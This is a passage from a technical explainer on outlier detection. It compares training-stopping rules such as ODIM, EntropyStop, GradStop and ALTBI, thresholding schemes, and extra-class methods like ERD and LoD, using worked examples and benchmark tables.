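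Class frequency also biases softmax confidence, but only through the labelled examples, so the number of outliers has no effect. When a model trains on a mixture of inliers and outliers, common outliers can reach a low loss too. A developer who replaces confidence with an unlabelled loss may still reject rare inliers, and may also start accepting the most common outliers.

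## How is a loss gap turned into a decision?

Cardio is a medical dataset of 1,831 records, of which 176 are outliers. *ODIM* trained a generative model on it without labels, then plotted the losses of inliers and outliers separately. The two distributions moved apart over the first 40 weight updates, but by update 500 they overlapped so much that the losses barely distinguished the groups. A developer therefore has to decide when to stop training and how high a record's loss must be for it to count as an outlier, with no labels to check either choice.

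### Stopping when the losses form two groups

ODIM starts with min-max scaling, which linearly rescales every variable to run from 0 to 1. The common alternative, standardisation, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which puts typical examples near zero and unusual ones far from it. Larger inputs have more influence early in training. For a simplified linear model with random initial weights, *ODIM* proves that the typical length of an example's gradient grows roughly with the square of the input's size, so an outlier twice as large as an inlier would have a gradient about four times as long. Min-max scaling tends to make the inputs more similar in size. On 30 tabular datasets, it gave an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.760 with standardisation.

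The model is an importance-weighted autoencoder. It turns each example into a short code with some random variation, and its loss approximates the negative log-likelihood of the example. After every ten updates, ODIM rescales the losses to run from 0 to 1 and fits a mixture of two Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves to them. It then measures how far apart the curves are with the Wasserstein distance. For curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, a common version of this distance is

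W = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²]

Suppose the curves have means of 0.2 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.15. The distance between them is 0.51. If more training moves the second mean to 0.3 and its standard deviation to 0.10, the distance falls to 0.11. ODIM stops training after ten checks in a row without a larger distance, then restores the weights that gave the largest one. It repeats this for ten models with different random initial weights and averages their losses.

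The researchers tested ODIM on ADBench, a public collection of 57 outlier-detection datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for ODIM and for the best of the seven competing methods in the paper's summary.

| Data | ODIM | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 46 tabular datasets | 0.757 | 0.740 (one-class support vector machine) |
| 6 image datasets | 0.813 | 0.757 (DTE, based on diffusion models) |

The image datasets consisted of embeddings from a pretrained vision transformer, so ODIM did not have to learn from raw pixels. ODIM is also fast because its training is short. On the cover dataset, which has 286,048 examples, it took 8 seconds, compared with 58 minutes for DeepSVDD and 6 seconds for an isolation forest.

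The stopping rule is less dependable than these averages suggest. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *ALTBI* that it often misses the best update and sometimes picks one at which inliers don't have lower losses than outliers. One possible reason is that ODIM's published pseudocode fits the two curves to a single batch of 128 examples. If 3% of the data are outliers, such a batch contains about four of them, which is very little data for fitting a curve. The distance also doesn't account for how many examples belong to each curve, so a few extreme losses can make it large.

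### Stopping at low loss entropy

EntropyStop, the method of Huang and colleagues, doesn't try to identify two groups. It divides each loss v_i by the sum of all the losses to get a share u_i, and computes the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ u_i log u_i, where u_i = v_i / Σ v_j

Entropy is highest when every example has an equal share of the total loss, and it falls when a few examples account for most of it. If training lowers the loss on the many inliers but leaves it high on the few outliers, the entropy should fall. It should rise again when the model starts to fit the outliers.

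Suppose a dataset has four inliers and one outlier:

| Stage | Inlier losses | Outlier loss | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.0 |
| Late | 0.04, 0.045, 0.055, 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.60 | 0.5 |

In the middle stage, the losses add up to 1, so each loss equals its share of the total, and the outlier's share is half. Each loss in the late stage is one-twentieth of its starting value, so the shares and the entropy are the same as at the start. The average loss fell throughout, so it did not show that detection had become worse.

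Entropy fluctuates from one update to the next, so EntropyStop computes it on a fixed random sample (1,024 examples in the main experiments) and accepts a new minimum only if the curve has fallen fairly smoothly. It divides the net fall since the last accepted minimum by the total distance the curve has moved up and down. If entropy goes from 1.50 up to 1.55 and then down to 1.45, the net fall is 0.05 and the total movement is 0.15, a ratio of 0.33. EntropyStop required a ratio above 0.1. Training stops after 100 updates without a new accepted minimum, and the model returns to the weights it had at the last accepted minimum.

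Huang and colleagues argue that when AUROC rises, entropy is more likely to fall than to rise. Their proof assumes that:

- outliers have a higher mean loss than inliers, and the total loss is falling
- AUROC is at least 0.5 but below 1
- no single example accounts for more than 1/e (about 37%) of the total loss
- each update changes the losses only slightly
- whether an outlier already has a higher loss than a given inlier is unrelated to whether the difference between them is growing
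- when AUROC rises, the difference grows in more than half of all outlier–inlier pairs.

The five-loss example breaks the 37% limit, but a sample of 1,024 rarely would. The bigger problem is the proof's last step, which goes from a statement about most pairs of examples to one about a weighted sum over all of them. A few large changes can outweigh many small ones in that sum. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect entropy and AUROC to move in opposite directions, but doesn't guarantee it.

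On 47 tabular datasets from ADBench, the correlation between loss entropy and AUROC was strongly negative on more than half and weak or positive on the rest. Using entropy to decide when to stop training still raised an autoencoder's average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.768, in less than 8% of the usual training time. RandNet and ROBOD, which combine many autoencoders, reached 0.728 and 0.736 and took far longer to train.

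A better stopping rule could have improved on EntropyStop. The team also recorded the highest AUROC that each model reached during training, which a developer could find only with labels. For DeepSVDD, this peak averaged 0.747, compared with 0.679 for EntropyStop and 0.637 for the fully trained model. For RDP, a network that learns to predict distances between randomly projected examples, the three figures were 0.798, 0.754 and 0.735. In both cases, EntropyStop achieved roughly a third of the possible improvement over full training.

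### Inliers with high losses

EntropyStop fails when many inliers have losses well above the outliers' mean. Huang and colleagues call these examples pseudo inliers. Suppose the outlier and one of the inliers with a loss of 0.1 swap losses in the middle stage of the five-loss example. The entropy is still 1.36 because the five values are the same, but the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.25, counting ties as half. Any rule that depends only on the collection of losses would give the same result before and after the swap, so ODIM's rule has the same weakness.

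Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for pseudo inliers. A dataset may contain several kinds of outlier while the labels cover only one, or the model's criterion for an outlier may not match the labels. In the first case, the detector is arguably right and the labels are incomplete, but a detector that flags blurred eczema photographs is still of little use to a clinic that wants to find unknown diseases. The team suggests using a small number of labelled outliers to check whether the model's assumptions suit the data.

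An earlier version of the work, *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping*, acknowledges that EntropyStop also has limited effectiveness on outliers at the edge of an inlier cluster. The gradients of these outliers point in much the same direction as those of nearby inliers, so training lowers the losses of both groups together.

### Stopping by gradients

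GradStop, by Zhang and colleagues, looks at gradients instead of the distribution of losses. After each epoch it computes the gradient of every example in an evaluation batch and keeps the k longest and the k shortest. Since outliers tend to have longer gradients, the first set should contain more outliers and the second more inliers. GradStop then measures the cohesion of each set, which is the length of the summed gradients divided by the sum of their lengths:

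C = ‖g_1 + … + g_k‖ / (‖g_1‖ + … + ‖g_k‖)

Cohesion is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel completely. In the earlier example with two weights, the cohesion is 0.98 for the four inlier gradients and 0.28 for the two outlier gradients. A large difference like this suggests that inlier priority still holds. GradStop ends training when the difference is small and has not grown for a set number of epochs. It ignores differences too slight to be informative, so that it doesn't stop before inlier priority has appeared.

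GradStop can also skip training. Before the first epoch, it measures the angle between the summed gradients of the two sets. If the angle is large, it keeps the randomly initialised model, on the assumption that the network's structure already separates the groups and training would probably make detection worse. This helps with models like DeepSVDD, which can get worse from the start of training.

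Zhang and colleagues compared the two stopping rules on the same 47 datasets. The table gives average AUROC.

| Model | Fully trained | EntropyStop | GradStop | Datasets GradStop improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.648 | 38 |
| Autoencoder | 0.758 | 0.769 | 0.775 | 24 |
| RDP | 0.742 | 0.744 | 0.747 | 22 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.747 | 17 |

GradStop had the highest average for all four models, but the improvement was large only for DeepSVDD. The variational autoencoder forces its codes to follow a fixed distribution, which prevents much of the late decline, so stopping early helps little. The size of the DeepSVDD improvement may also depend on the training settings. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, which used different settings, EntropyStop improved DeepSVDD by 0.042 rather than 0.008.

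An isolation forest, which has no training epochs to choose between, had an average AUROC of 0.762 in the same comparison. The autoencoder with GradStop had a higher average AUROC, but the isolation forest had a slightly better average rank among the ten methods, 4.9 against 5.0. A developer who doesn't need a neural network for other reasons can avoid the stopping problem by using an isolation forest, with very little loss in accuracy.

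### Averaging over a fixed period

ALTBI replaces the stopping rule with a fixed schedule. After ten ordinary updates, it makes each batch 3% larger than the one before, so batches grow from 128 examples to about 1,300 by update 80. It trains on all but the 8% of examples with the highest losses in each batch. An example's score is its average loss over updates 61 to 80, which makes the score less sensitive to any single badly chosen update. ALTBI computes this score from one model, while ODIM uses ten.

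Cho and colleagues decided to leave out the highest losses after an experiment on PageBlocks, a dataset of document layouts. They varied the outlier share from 1% to 9%, and losses separated outliers from the other data more clearly when there were fewer of them. Removing likely outliers during training should therefore improve the separation and make the remaining ones easier to remove.

They prove that the share of outliers among the examples used for training can shrink towards zero if the separation already exists and continues. But the proof sets the threshold at the mean loss of the inliers, which a developer can't calculate without labels. Leaving out a fixed 8% doesn't give the same guarantee. If outliers make up 20% of a batch, removing 8 of every 100 examples leaves at least 12 outliers among the other 92, or 13%, even with a perfect ranking. The team tried several values on ADBench,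 the collection they used for their main results, and 8% gave the best average result, so it may suit those datasets better than new ones.

Kim and Kim later tested both methods on all 57 datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.757 for ALTBI and 0.751 for ODIM. ALTBI's fixed schedule therefore seems to be at least as good as ODIM's search for the best update, and it takes much less computation.

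### Asking for a few labels

Inliers with high losses and outliers with low ones are hard to correct from the losses alone. IMBoost, which Kang, Park and Kim (2026), in *Memorize Early, Then Query*, present as an extension of ALTBI, asks a person to label a small number of examples during training. It begins with ALTBI's schedule. In a second phase it requests labels in five rounds and trains on the loss

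L = L_batch + 2 L_labelled inliers − L_labelled outliers

The first term is ALTBI's loss with the highest values left out. Because of the minus sign, training pushes up the losses of known outliers. A loss can rise without limit, which could make training unstable, so IMBoost uses a different estimate of the likelihood for the outlier term.

Labels are expensive, so it matters which examples get them. IMBoost fits two Gaussians to the losses, as ODIM does, and treats the one with the lower mean as the inliers. It then requests labels for the examples whose probability of being inliers is closest to 0.4, because labeling examples with very low or very high losses would mostly confirm what the model already indicates.

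The labels also help set the threshold above which IMBoost leaves examples out of the batch loss. The threshold is 60% of the 92nd percentile of the losses plus 40% of the labelled inliers' mean loss. If the percentile is 1.0 and the mean is 0.3, the threshold is 0.72, so IMBoost leaves out more than the top 8%. Including the mean moves the threshold part of the way towards the one in Cho and colleagues' proof.

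Kang and colleagues prove that the gap between the two groups' losses grows during the second phase. The proof assumes that the gap already exists and that the labelled examples are drawn randomly from each group, whereas IMBoost picks ambiguous ones. In tests on nearly 60 datasets, IMBoost outperformed other methods that request labels. In an extension of ODIM, labels raised the average AUROC on several tabular datasets from 0.885 with no labelled outliers to 0.947 with a labelled proportion of 0.3.

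### From a ranking to a verdict

AUROC measures only how well these methods rank examples, but a clinic that has to send some photographs to a specialist also needs a threshold. The methods already set thresholds in two ways during training, though not for the final decision. ALTBI uses a fixed quantile to leave out examples, and ODIM and IMBoost fit two Gaussians. Another option is two-cluster K-means, which LoD applies to its losses. It splits the losses into two groups to minimize the total squared distance to the group means, which puts the threshold halfway between the means.

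A fixed quantile assumes that the developer knows the outlier share. On ADBench this share ranges from 0.03% to 40%, so no single quantile could suit every dataset. Flagging the top 8% of losses on smtp, which has 30 outliers among 95,156 examples, produces about 7,600 alarms, nearly all of them false. On SpamBase, where 1,679 of 4,207 examples are outliers, the same rule catches at most 20% of the outliers. However, a quantile lets the developer control the number of alarms, which matters if a specialist can review only 50 photographs a day.

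The Gaussian fit uses the losses to estimate the outlier share and the mean and spread of each group. It assumes that each group's losses roughly follow a bell curve, as those on Cardio seemed to do early in training. If the inlier losses had a long tail of high values, the second curve might cover that tail instead of the outliers.

K-means doesn't need an outlier share or a particular curve, but it works best when the groups have similar sizes and spreads. Suppose 90% of losses are inliers with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and 10% are outliers with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, both bell-shaped. The three methods then give these results:

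| Method | Cut | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8% of losses | 0.75 | 20% |
| Two Gaussians, at equal probability | 0.38 | 2% |
| Two-cluster K-means | 0.63 | 11% |

Almost no inliers exceed any of the three cuts. The Gaussian fit does best here because the example satisfies its assumption exactly. K-means places the cut too high because it ignores the wider spread of the outliers' losses.

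K-means can do much worse when outliers are rare. Suppose the inliers are as before, but only 1% of the examples are outliers, all with a loss of 0.4. Separating the two groups reduces the mean squared distance by about 0.0004, but splitting the inliers in half reduces it by about 0.0016. The best K-means solution therefore flags roughly half the inliers, even though the outliers' losses are four standard deviations above the inliers' mean.

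All three methods also assume that the high losses belong to the outliers. Kang and colleagues describe a measurement error that gives many outliers nearly identical values, so the model learns them before the inliers. Even if the losses then formed two clearly separate groups and the cut fell between them, the detector would flag the inliers. Labelling a few examples from each side of the cut would reveal the mistake.

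## How does labelling the mixture as an extra class separate it?

A detector that compares losses on unlabelled data has to assume that the outliers have the higher losses. A developer who also has labelled inliers can determine in advance which group should have the higher losses by giving every example in the mixture the same new label. This label is correct for the outliers and wrong for the inliers, so finding the outliers becomes a matter of finding the correct labels. The mixture's inliers should have the higher losses because they resemble the labelled inliers, which the model is trained to assign to other classes.

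### Early learning under wrong labels

A large enough network can fit labels assigned at random. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) investigated whether networks learn real data in the same way. They trained a small network for one epoch from 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. The network got many real examples consistently right or consistently wrong, while random examples differed much less in difficulty. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise individual examples later. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could hinder memorisation of noise without harming performance on real data.

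In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) randomly changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the altered data. During an initial phase, called early learning, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images. Only later did it learn the wrong labels.

A small example shows the reason for this order. With cross-entropy, each example pulls on the network with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability of its label. Suppose 100 photographs show eczema, but 20 are labelled psoriasis, and these are the only two classes. If the network starts by giving every photograph a 0.5 probability of eczema, the correct labels pull with a total strength of 40 and the wrong ones with 10, so the probability rises. At 0.9 the totals are 8 and 18, so the probability falls. The pulls balance at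 0.8, where both are 16. To lower the loss further, the network has to memorise individual details that distinguish the 20 mislabelled photographs.

Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained to separate two high-dimensional clusters goes through both phases. Its accuracy in predicting the true labels of mislabelled examples first rises from about one-half to nearly 1, but with unlimited training it fits every wrong label.

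*CTRL* (Yue and Jha, 2022) uses this delay to find label errors. It records each example's loss at every epoch, smooths the curve, and clusters the examples within each label with K-means. Examples in the cluster with the higher curves are probably mislabelled. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, CTRL correctly judged 97.4% of labels as right or wrong, compared with 92.6% for confident learning, which uses only the final predictions. When all the labels were correct, CTRL still flagged about 2% of them as wrong.

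### ERD: one known label at a time

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, apply early learning to outliers. They imagine a hospital that already has a classifier for known diseases and wants to check each week's unlabelled X-rays for new ones. Their method, ERD, has six steps:

1. Start from a classifier trained on the labelled inliers.
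2. Choose one of the known classes and give its label to the whole mixture.
3. Continue training on the labelled inliers and the relabelled mixture together.
4. Keep the weights from the epoch with the highest accuracy on held-out labelled inliers.
5. Return to the original classifier and repeat with a different label. The main experiments used three labels, and so three networks.
6. Flag the inputs on which the networks disagree.

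ERD measures disagreement with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' class probabilities. It averages this distance over all pairs of networks. Suppose a skin clinic trains two networks and labels the mixture as eczema for one and as psoriasis for the other. The table gives example probabilities for eczema, psoriasis and acne.

| Photograph | Mixture labelled eczema | Mixture labelled psoriasis | Disagreement |
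|---|---|---|---|
| Acne | 0.10, 0.03, 0.87 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Eczema | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 | 0.12 |
| New rash | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.05, 0.91, 0.04 | 0.85 |

ERD needs more than one label because the network that learned to call the mixture eczema gives that answer for both the eczema photograph and the new rash. The other network calls the rash psoriasis but still recognises the eczema, because many labelled examples of eczema contradict the wrong label.

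Training has to stop before the networks memorise the wrong labels, or their predictions would differ on inliers too. In an experiment with the house-number digits 0 to 4 as inliers and 5 to 9 as outliers, the networks fitted the artificial label on the outliers first and on the inliers much later. Accuracy on held-out inliers began to fall after seven epochs, because the network had started to give some of them the artificial label. A developer can observe this drop without any labelled outliers. This signal isn't available when the data is fully unlabelled, so stopping rules for that case use the losses or gradients to estimate when to stop.

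Țifrea and colleagues prove that a two-layer network has a stopping time at which it fits the labelled inliers, the outliers and any inliers whose artificial label happens to be correct, but not the mislabelled inliers. The proof assumes that the data form clusters of similar size and that wrong labels make up at most a fixed share of each cluster. ERD worked in experiments with far fewer outliers than inliers, so the requirement of similar sizes seems stricter than necessary.

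Only a small share of the inliers had wrong labels in these experiments. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, one setup had 40,000 labelled images and 5,000 inliers in the mixture. Even if the artificial label was wrong for all 5,000, only 11% of the inliers were mislabelled.

### LoD: a label that no inlier has

LoD, the method of Geng and colleagues, needs only one network for this step because its artificial label is a new class, K+1. An eczema photograph in the mixture can't have this label correctly, so there is no need to repeat the training with another label. LoD works as follows:

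1. Label every example in the mixture as class K+1.
2. Train a classifier with K+1 classes on the labelled inliers and the mixture together.
3. At each epoch, record the loss of each mixture example against the label K+1.
4. Average each example's losses over all epochs.
5. Split the averages into two groups with K-means.
6. Take the group with the lower losses as the candidate outliers.
7. Train a second detector to separate these candidates from the labelled inliers.

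The classifier in step 2 minimises the sum of two averages:

L = mean of −log p(y | x) over labelled inliers + mean of −log p(K+1 | x) over the mixture

Here y is the correct known class. Geng and colleagues train for 100 epochs with a dropout rate of 0.3. Each batch of 128 examples contains 96 labelled inliers and 32 mixture examples.

In the skin clinic, the classifier would have four classes, and an untrained network that gives each a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of 1.39 on every mixture example. The losses over five epochs might look like this:

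| Mixture example | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 1.3, 1.0 | 1.16 |
| Another eczema | 1.4, 1.5, 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 1.20 |
| Carpet | 1.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.48 |
| New rash | 1.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.74 |

K-means puts the two eczema photographs in one group, with a mean loss of 1.18, and the carpet and the rash in the other, with a mean loss of 0.61. The cut is halfway between the two means, at about 0.90. The loss gap is the mean outlier loss minus the mean inlier loss, which is −0.57 here. A developer who flagged high losses as outliers, as with an autoencoder, would send the eczema photographs to the second detector.

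Averaging each example's losses discards how much they fluctuate. Geng and colleagues observe that inliers' losses are higher than outliers' and also fluctuate more. CTRL clusters whole loss curves instead of averages. Yue and Jha warn that average losses don't form two clear peaks when fewer than about 20% of labels are wrong, so a small group can be hard to see this way.

LoD uses the losses only to select training data. The second detector works much like SAL's and adds one linear output to a classifier already trained on the labelled inliers. For a new input, LoD uses this output, which requires no label or record of past losses. LoD's published FPR95 and AUROC therefore measure the second detector and are only indirect evidence of how well the losses separated the mixture, much as SAL's results are only indirect evidence of how well its gradients did.

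### The gap in an ideal classifier

Early learning suggests that the gap is temporary, but some of it would remain in a perfectly trained classifier that could not memorise individual examples. The two averages in LoD's loss have equal weight. At an input x, the label K+1 therefore competes with the known labels in proportion to how common x is in each set. With P_in and P_wild as the densities of the labelled inliers and the mixture, the loss is lowest when

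p(K+1 | x) = P_wild(x) / [P_in(x) + P_wild(x)]

By the contamination formula, P_wild = (1 − π)P_in + πP_out. If inliers and outliers don't overlap, P_out is zero at every inlier, so P_wild is (1 − π)P_in and P_in cancels:

p(K+1 | inlier) = (1 − π) / (2 − π)

At every outlier P_in is zero, so the probability is 1 and the loss is 0. The inlier's loss depends on the outlier share:

| Outlier share (π) | Inlier's probability for class K+1 | Inlier loss | Outlier loss |
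|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.40 | 0 |

In LoD, more outliers make the gap larger, because fewer inliers then have the wrong label. With inlier priority, more outliers usually make separation harder. LoD also doesn't depend on whether the outliers resemble one another. For example, an autoencoder could mistake a common new rash for an inlier, but LoD would give it a low loss and so count it as an outlier.

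The ideal loss also avoids the bias against rare classes. If acne makes up 5% of the labelled inliers and 5% of the inliers in the mixture, both densities are small but their ratio is the same as for eczema. With π at 0.1, acne's loss is still 0.75. The bias returns if a class is more common among the mixture's inliers than among the labelled ones. If acne makes up 15% of the mixture's inliers, the probability of class K+1 rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. K-means would set its threshold near 0.37 and treat acne as an outlier.

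Overlap makes near outliers harder to separate. Let r be P_out/P_in, the density of outliers at x relative to that of inliers. Then

p(K+1 | x) = (1 − π + πr) / (2 − π + πr)

Suppose r is 9. If π is 0.5, the probability is 0.83 and the loss is 0.18, well below a cut near 0.55. If π is 0.1, the loss is 0.44, which is above a cut near 0.37, so the input falls on the inlier side. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because when outliers are that rare, only half of the mixture examples at such a point are outliers.

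Unlike this ideal, a real network may not have learned the features that distinguish a near outlier. It can also memorise a mislabelled inlier, which lowers that inlier's loss below the values in the table.

### A binary classifier in disguise

The known classes don't appear in the formula for p(K+1 | x), so an ideal classifier with only two classes, "labelled inliers" and "mixture", would give the same probability. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) analyses this connection for networks that learn an extra class from known outliers. For an ideal network of this kind, 1 − p(K+1 | x) equals the probability that x is an inlier, which is what a binary classifier of inliers and outliers would output.

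When the extra class is a mixture, p(K+1 | x) still rises with P_out/P_in for any π above zero. An ideal network trained on a mixture therefore ranks inputs in the same order as one trained on pure outliers, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same. The inliers in the mixture only reduce the gap between inlier and outlier scores.

Labelling the mixture as an extra class is a standard idea in learning from positive and unlabelled data, where a developer has labelled examples of one class and a mixture of that class with others. One method, nnPU, corrects the loss for the positive examples hidden in the mixture, but it needs to know the outlier share. Țifrea and colleagues compared it with a simpler classifier that learns to separate the training set from the mixture and stops training early. The two methods share an ideal solution, but their results with real networks were very different. With half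 of the CIFAR-10 classes as outliers, the simpler classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 and nnPU had 0.61, even though nnPU received the true share. With half of the house-number digits as outliers, nnPU did better, with 0.96 against 0.81.

If the ideal loss doesn't depend on the known classes, their labels may help LoD mainly by giving the network better features. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with known outliers. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, a binary classifier had an average FPR95 of 23.5% when trained alone and 19.6% when it shared a network with an ordinary classifier. With CIFAR-100, sharing the network lowered the average only from 32.5% to 31.9%.

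A network with an extra class also lets a developer compare loss and confidence directly, by ignoring class K+1 and using the largest probability among the known classes as the confidence. In an ideal network, this confidence equals the probability that x is an inlier times the probability of its most likely disease given that it is an inlier. Suppose one photograph has a 0.9 probability of being an inlier but, if it is one, is equally likely to show eczema or psoriasis. Its confidence is 0.45. Another has a 0.6 probability of being an inlier and, if it is one, a 0.95 probability of showing acne, so its confidence is 0.57. Confidence therefore ranks the second photograph as the likelier inlier, even though the loss against class K+1 ranks the first higher.

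In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, the better score depended on the outliers. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with photographs from OpenImages, a general image collection, in the extra class. On new OpenImages photographs, the extra-class score had an FPR95 of 0.05%, compared with 1.65% for the known-class confidence. On CIFAR-100 images, which were not among the training outliers, the extra-class score had 72% and the known-class confidence had 55%. LoD uses its losses only to sort the mixture it trained on, so the OpenImages result is more relevant to its filter. However, the OpenImages photographs were all labelled correctly, whereas LoD's mixture contains mislabelled inliers.

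### What LoD's theory guarantees

Geng and colleagues base their own theory on early learning rather than on the ideal classifier. They use the two-cluster model of Liu and colleagues and a bound on the loss gap from Yue and Jha. The cluster centres are v and −v, where v has length 1, and σ is the spread within each cluster. The classifier has a single weight vector θ. For n mixture examples with losses of at most R, the guarantee is that, with high probability,

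mean inlier loss − mean outlier loss ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−θᵀv + ½‖θ‖²σ²) − O(R/√n)

The right-hand side is positive only if θᵀv − ½‖θ‖²σ² exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. But the early-learning result that Geng and colleagues cite covers only the steps before θᵀv reaches 0.1. During those steps, the guaranteed gap is below −0.81, so the theorem would still hold if the outliers had the higher losses.

The problem lies in the bound, because the model implies a positive gap. Let m be how strongly the classifier favours an example's true cluster. The loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) with a correct label and log(1 + exp(m)) with a wrong one, a difference of m. On average m equals θᵀv, so the expected gap is θᵀv. The table compares this gap with the one the bound guarantees when σ is negligible and n is very large.

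| θᵀv | Inlier loss | Outlier loss | Gap in the model | Guaranteed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.73 |

Any progress towards v therefore produces a gap in the right direction, even during the phase that the cited result covers. However, both the guarantee and this calculation assume that θ is independent of the examples, when in fact θ is trained on them. A network that memorises the examples can close the gap.

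The model also assumes that labels in both clusters are equally likely to be wrong. In LoD, only the inliers in the mixture are mislabelled. The gap keeps the same direction, because all mixture examples have the same target and an inlier therefore has a higher loss than an outlier whenever the network gives it a lower probability for class K+1. But the proof that training moves θ towards v no longer applies as written. The proof for ERD fits better, because it limits the share of wrong labels in each cluster and allows some clusters to have none.

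One-sided errors also weaken a common explanation of early learning. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) says that noisy examples have little effect at first because their gradients are inconsistent and may cancel out. This is plausible for random labels, but in LoD every mislabelled inlier has the same wrong label, so their gradients are largely consistent. Opposing gradients from the labelled inliers limit the effect of the mislabelled ones, as in the ideal classifier.

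### Which examples dominate training

Geng and colleagues argue that the labelled inliers and the outliers in the mixture jointly dominate LoD's training, which would prevent model bias. They rewrite the loss as three separate averages, one each for the labelled inliers, the mixture's inliers and its outliers. But the loss that LoD minimises has only two averages, and the one for the mixture covers inliers and outliers together. The weights are therefore different:

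| Group | Weight in the rewritten loss | Weight in the stated loss, π = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled inliers | 1 | 1 |
| Inliers in the mixture | 1 | 0.9 |
| Outliers in the mixture | 1 | 0.1 |

The separate averages also undermine the argument's comparison of batch counts. A batch has 96 labelled inliers and at most 32 mislabelled ones, but each mixture example has a weight of 1/32 and each labelled inlier only 1/96, so the extra weight per example exactly offsets the smaller number. With 10% outliers in the mixture, mislabelled examples make up 23% of the inliers in a typical batch but carry 47% of their weight, which leaves the correct labels with a narrow majority.

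Averaging over the whole batch instead would make the ideal inlier loss depend on the counts. With the same 3:1 ratio and 10% outliers, it would be 1.47 rather than 0.75.

The outliers have the smallest weight of the three groups, so "dominate" is too strong, but they can still shape the network when no similar inliers counteract their label. In the eczema example, the probability settled at 0.8 because the wrong labels pushed it down. Nothing pushes it down for an outlier that looks nothing like the inliers, so training can keep raising the probability of class K+1 towards 1. For a near outlier, labelled inliers with similar features pull the prediction towards the known classes. Unlike SAL, LoD therefore lets outliers affect the filter's weights, but the advantage should be smallest for the outliers that are hardest to detect.

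### Batch ratio and training length

Geng and colleagues varied the batch ratio to test their argument that more labelled inliers per batch improve detection. The table gives FPR95 after the second detector. The inliers came from CIFAR-100 for Places and Textures, and from six and four CIFAR-10 classes, respectively, in the last two columns.

| Labelled inliers to mixture | Places | Textures | Other 4 CIFAR-10 classes | 10 CIFAR-100 classes |
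|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:6 | 10.5% | 8.9% | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| 1:3 | 8.2% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| 1:1 | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 3:1 | 3.3% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| 6:1 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Performance improved as the ratio rose in three columns, but on Places the 6:1 ratio was worse than 3:1, and classification accuracy fell from 72.2% to 71.4%. The team nonetheless writes that performance consistently improves as the ratio rises.

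The overall improvement is real, but the stated loss doesn't predict it, because each part has the same weight at every ratio and so the ideal gap stays the same. The improvement may come from reduced memorisation. With fewer mixture examples in each batch, the network trains on each of them less often relative to the labelled inliers, and has less chance to memorise its wrong label. The ratio also changes how noisy each average is, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

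Varying the training length tests more directly whether the gap is temporary. If the network memorised the wrong labels soon after early learning, training for 500 epochs should work less well than training for 100, because many of the losses in each average would come from after memorisation.

| Epochs | FPR95, Textures | FPR95, other 4 CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.79% | 2.56% |
| 200 | 4.17% | 2.37% |
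| 300 | 4.02% | 2.36% |
| 400 | 3.82% | 2.33% |
| 500 | 3.60% | 2.31% |

Longer training helped in both tests, though the improvement on CIFAR-10 was only 0.25 percentage points, and accuracy in the Textures test fell from 73.3% to 72.3%. Geng and colleagues infer that early learning lasts unusually long in LoD because the batch ratio keeps the share of wrong labels low. Judging by the ideal classifier, much of the gap may instead come from a lasting conflict between labels, which doesn't depend on the network being at an early stage. Dropout may also help, since Arpit and colleagues found that it hinders memorisation.

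ERD's networks had to stop training after seven epochs in the house-number experiment, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. ERD fails on an inlier once a network's prediction switches to the artificial label, while LoD works as long as the inlier's average loss stays above the outliers'.

Neither LoD experiment tests the filter separately. LoD's published algorithm trains the filter and the second detector for the same number of epochs, so some of the gain from longer training may come from the second detector. A clearer test would count the inliers and outliers that K-means misclassified after each number of epochs.

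## Do losses beat confidence when both use the same data?

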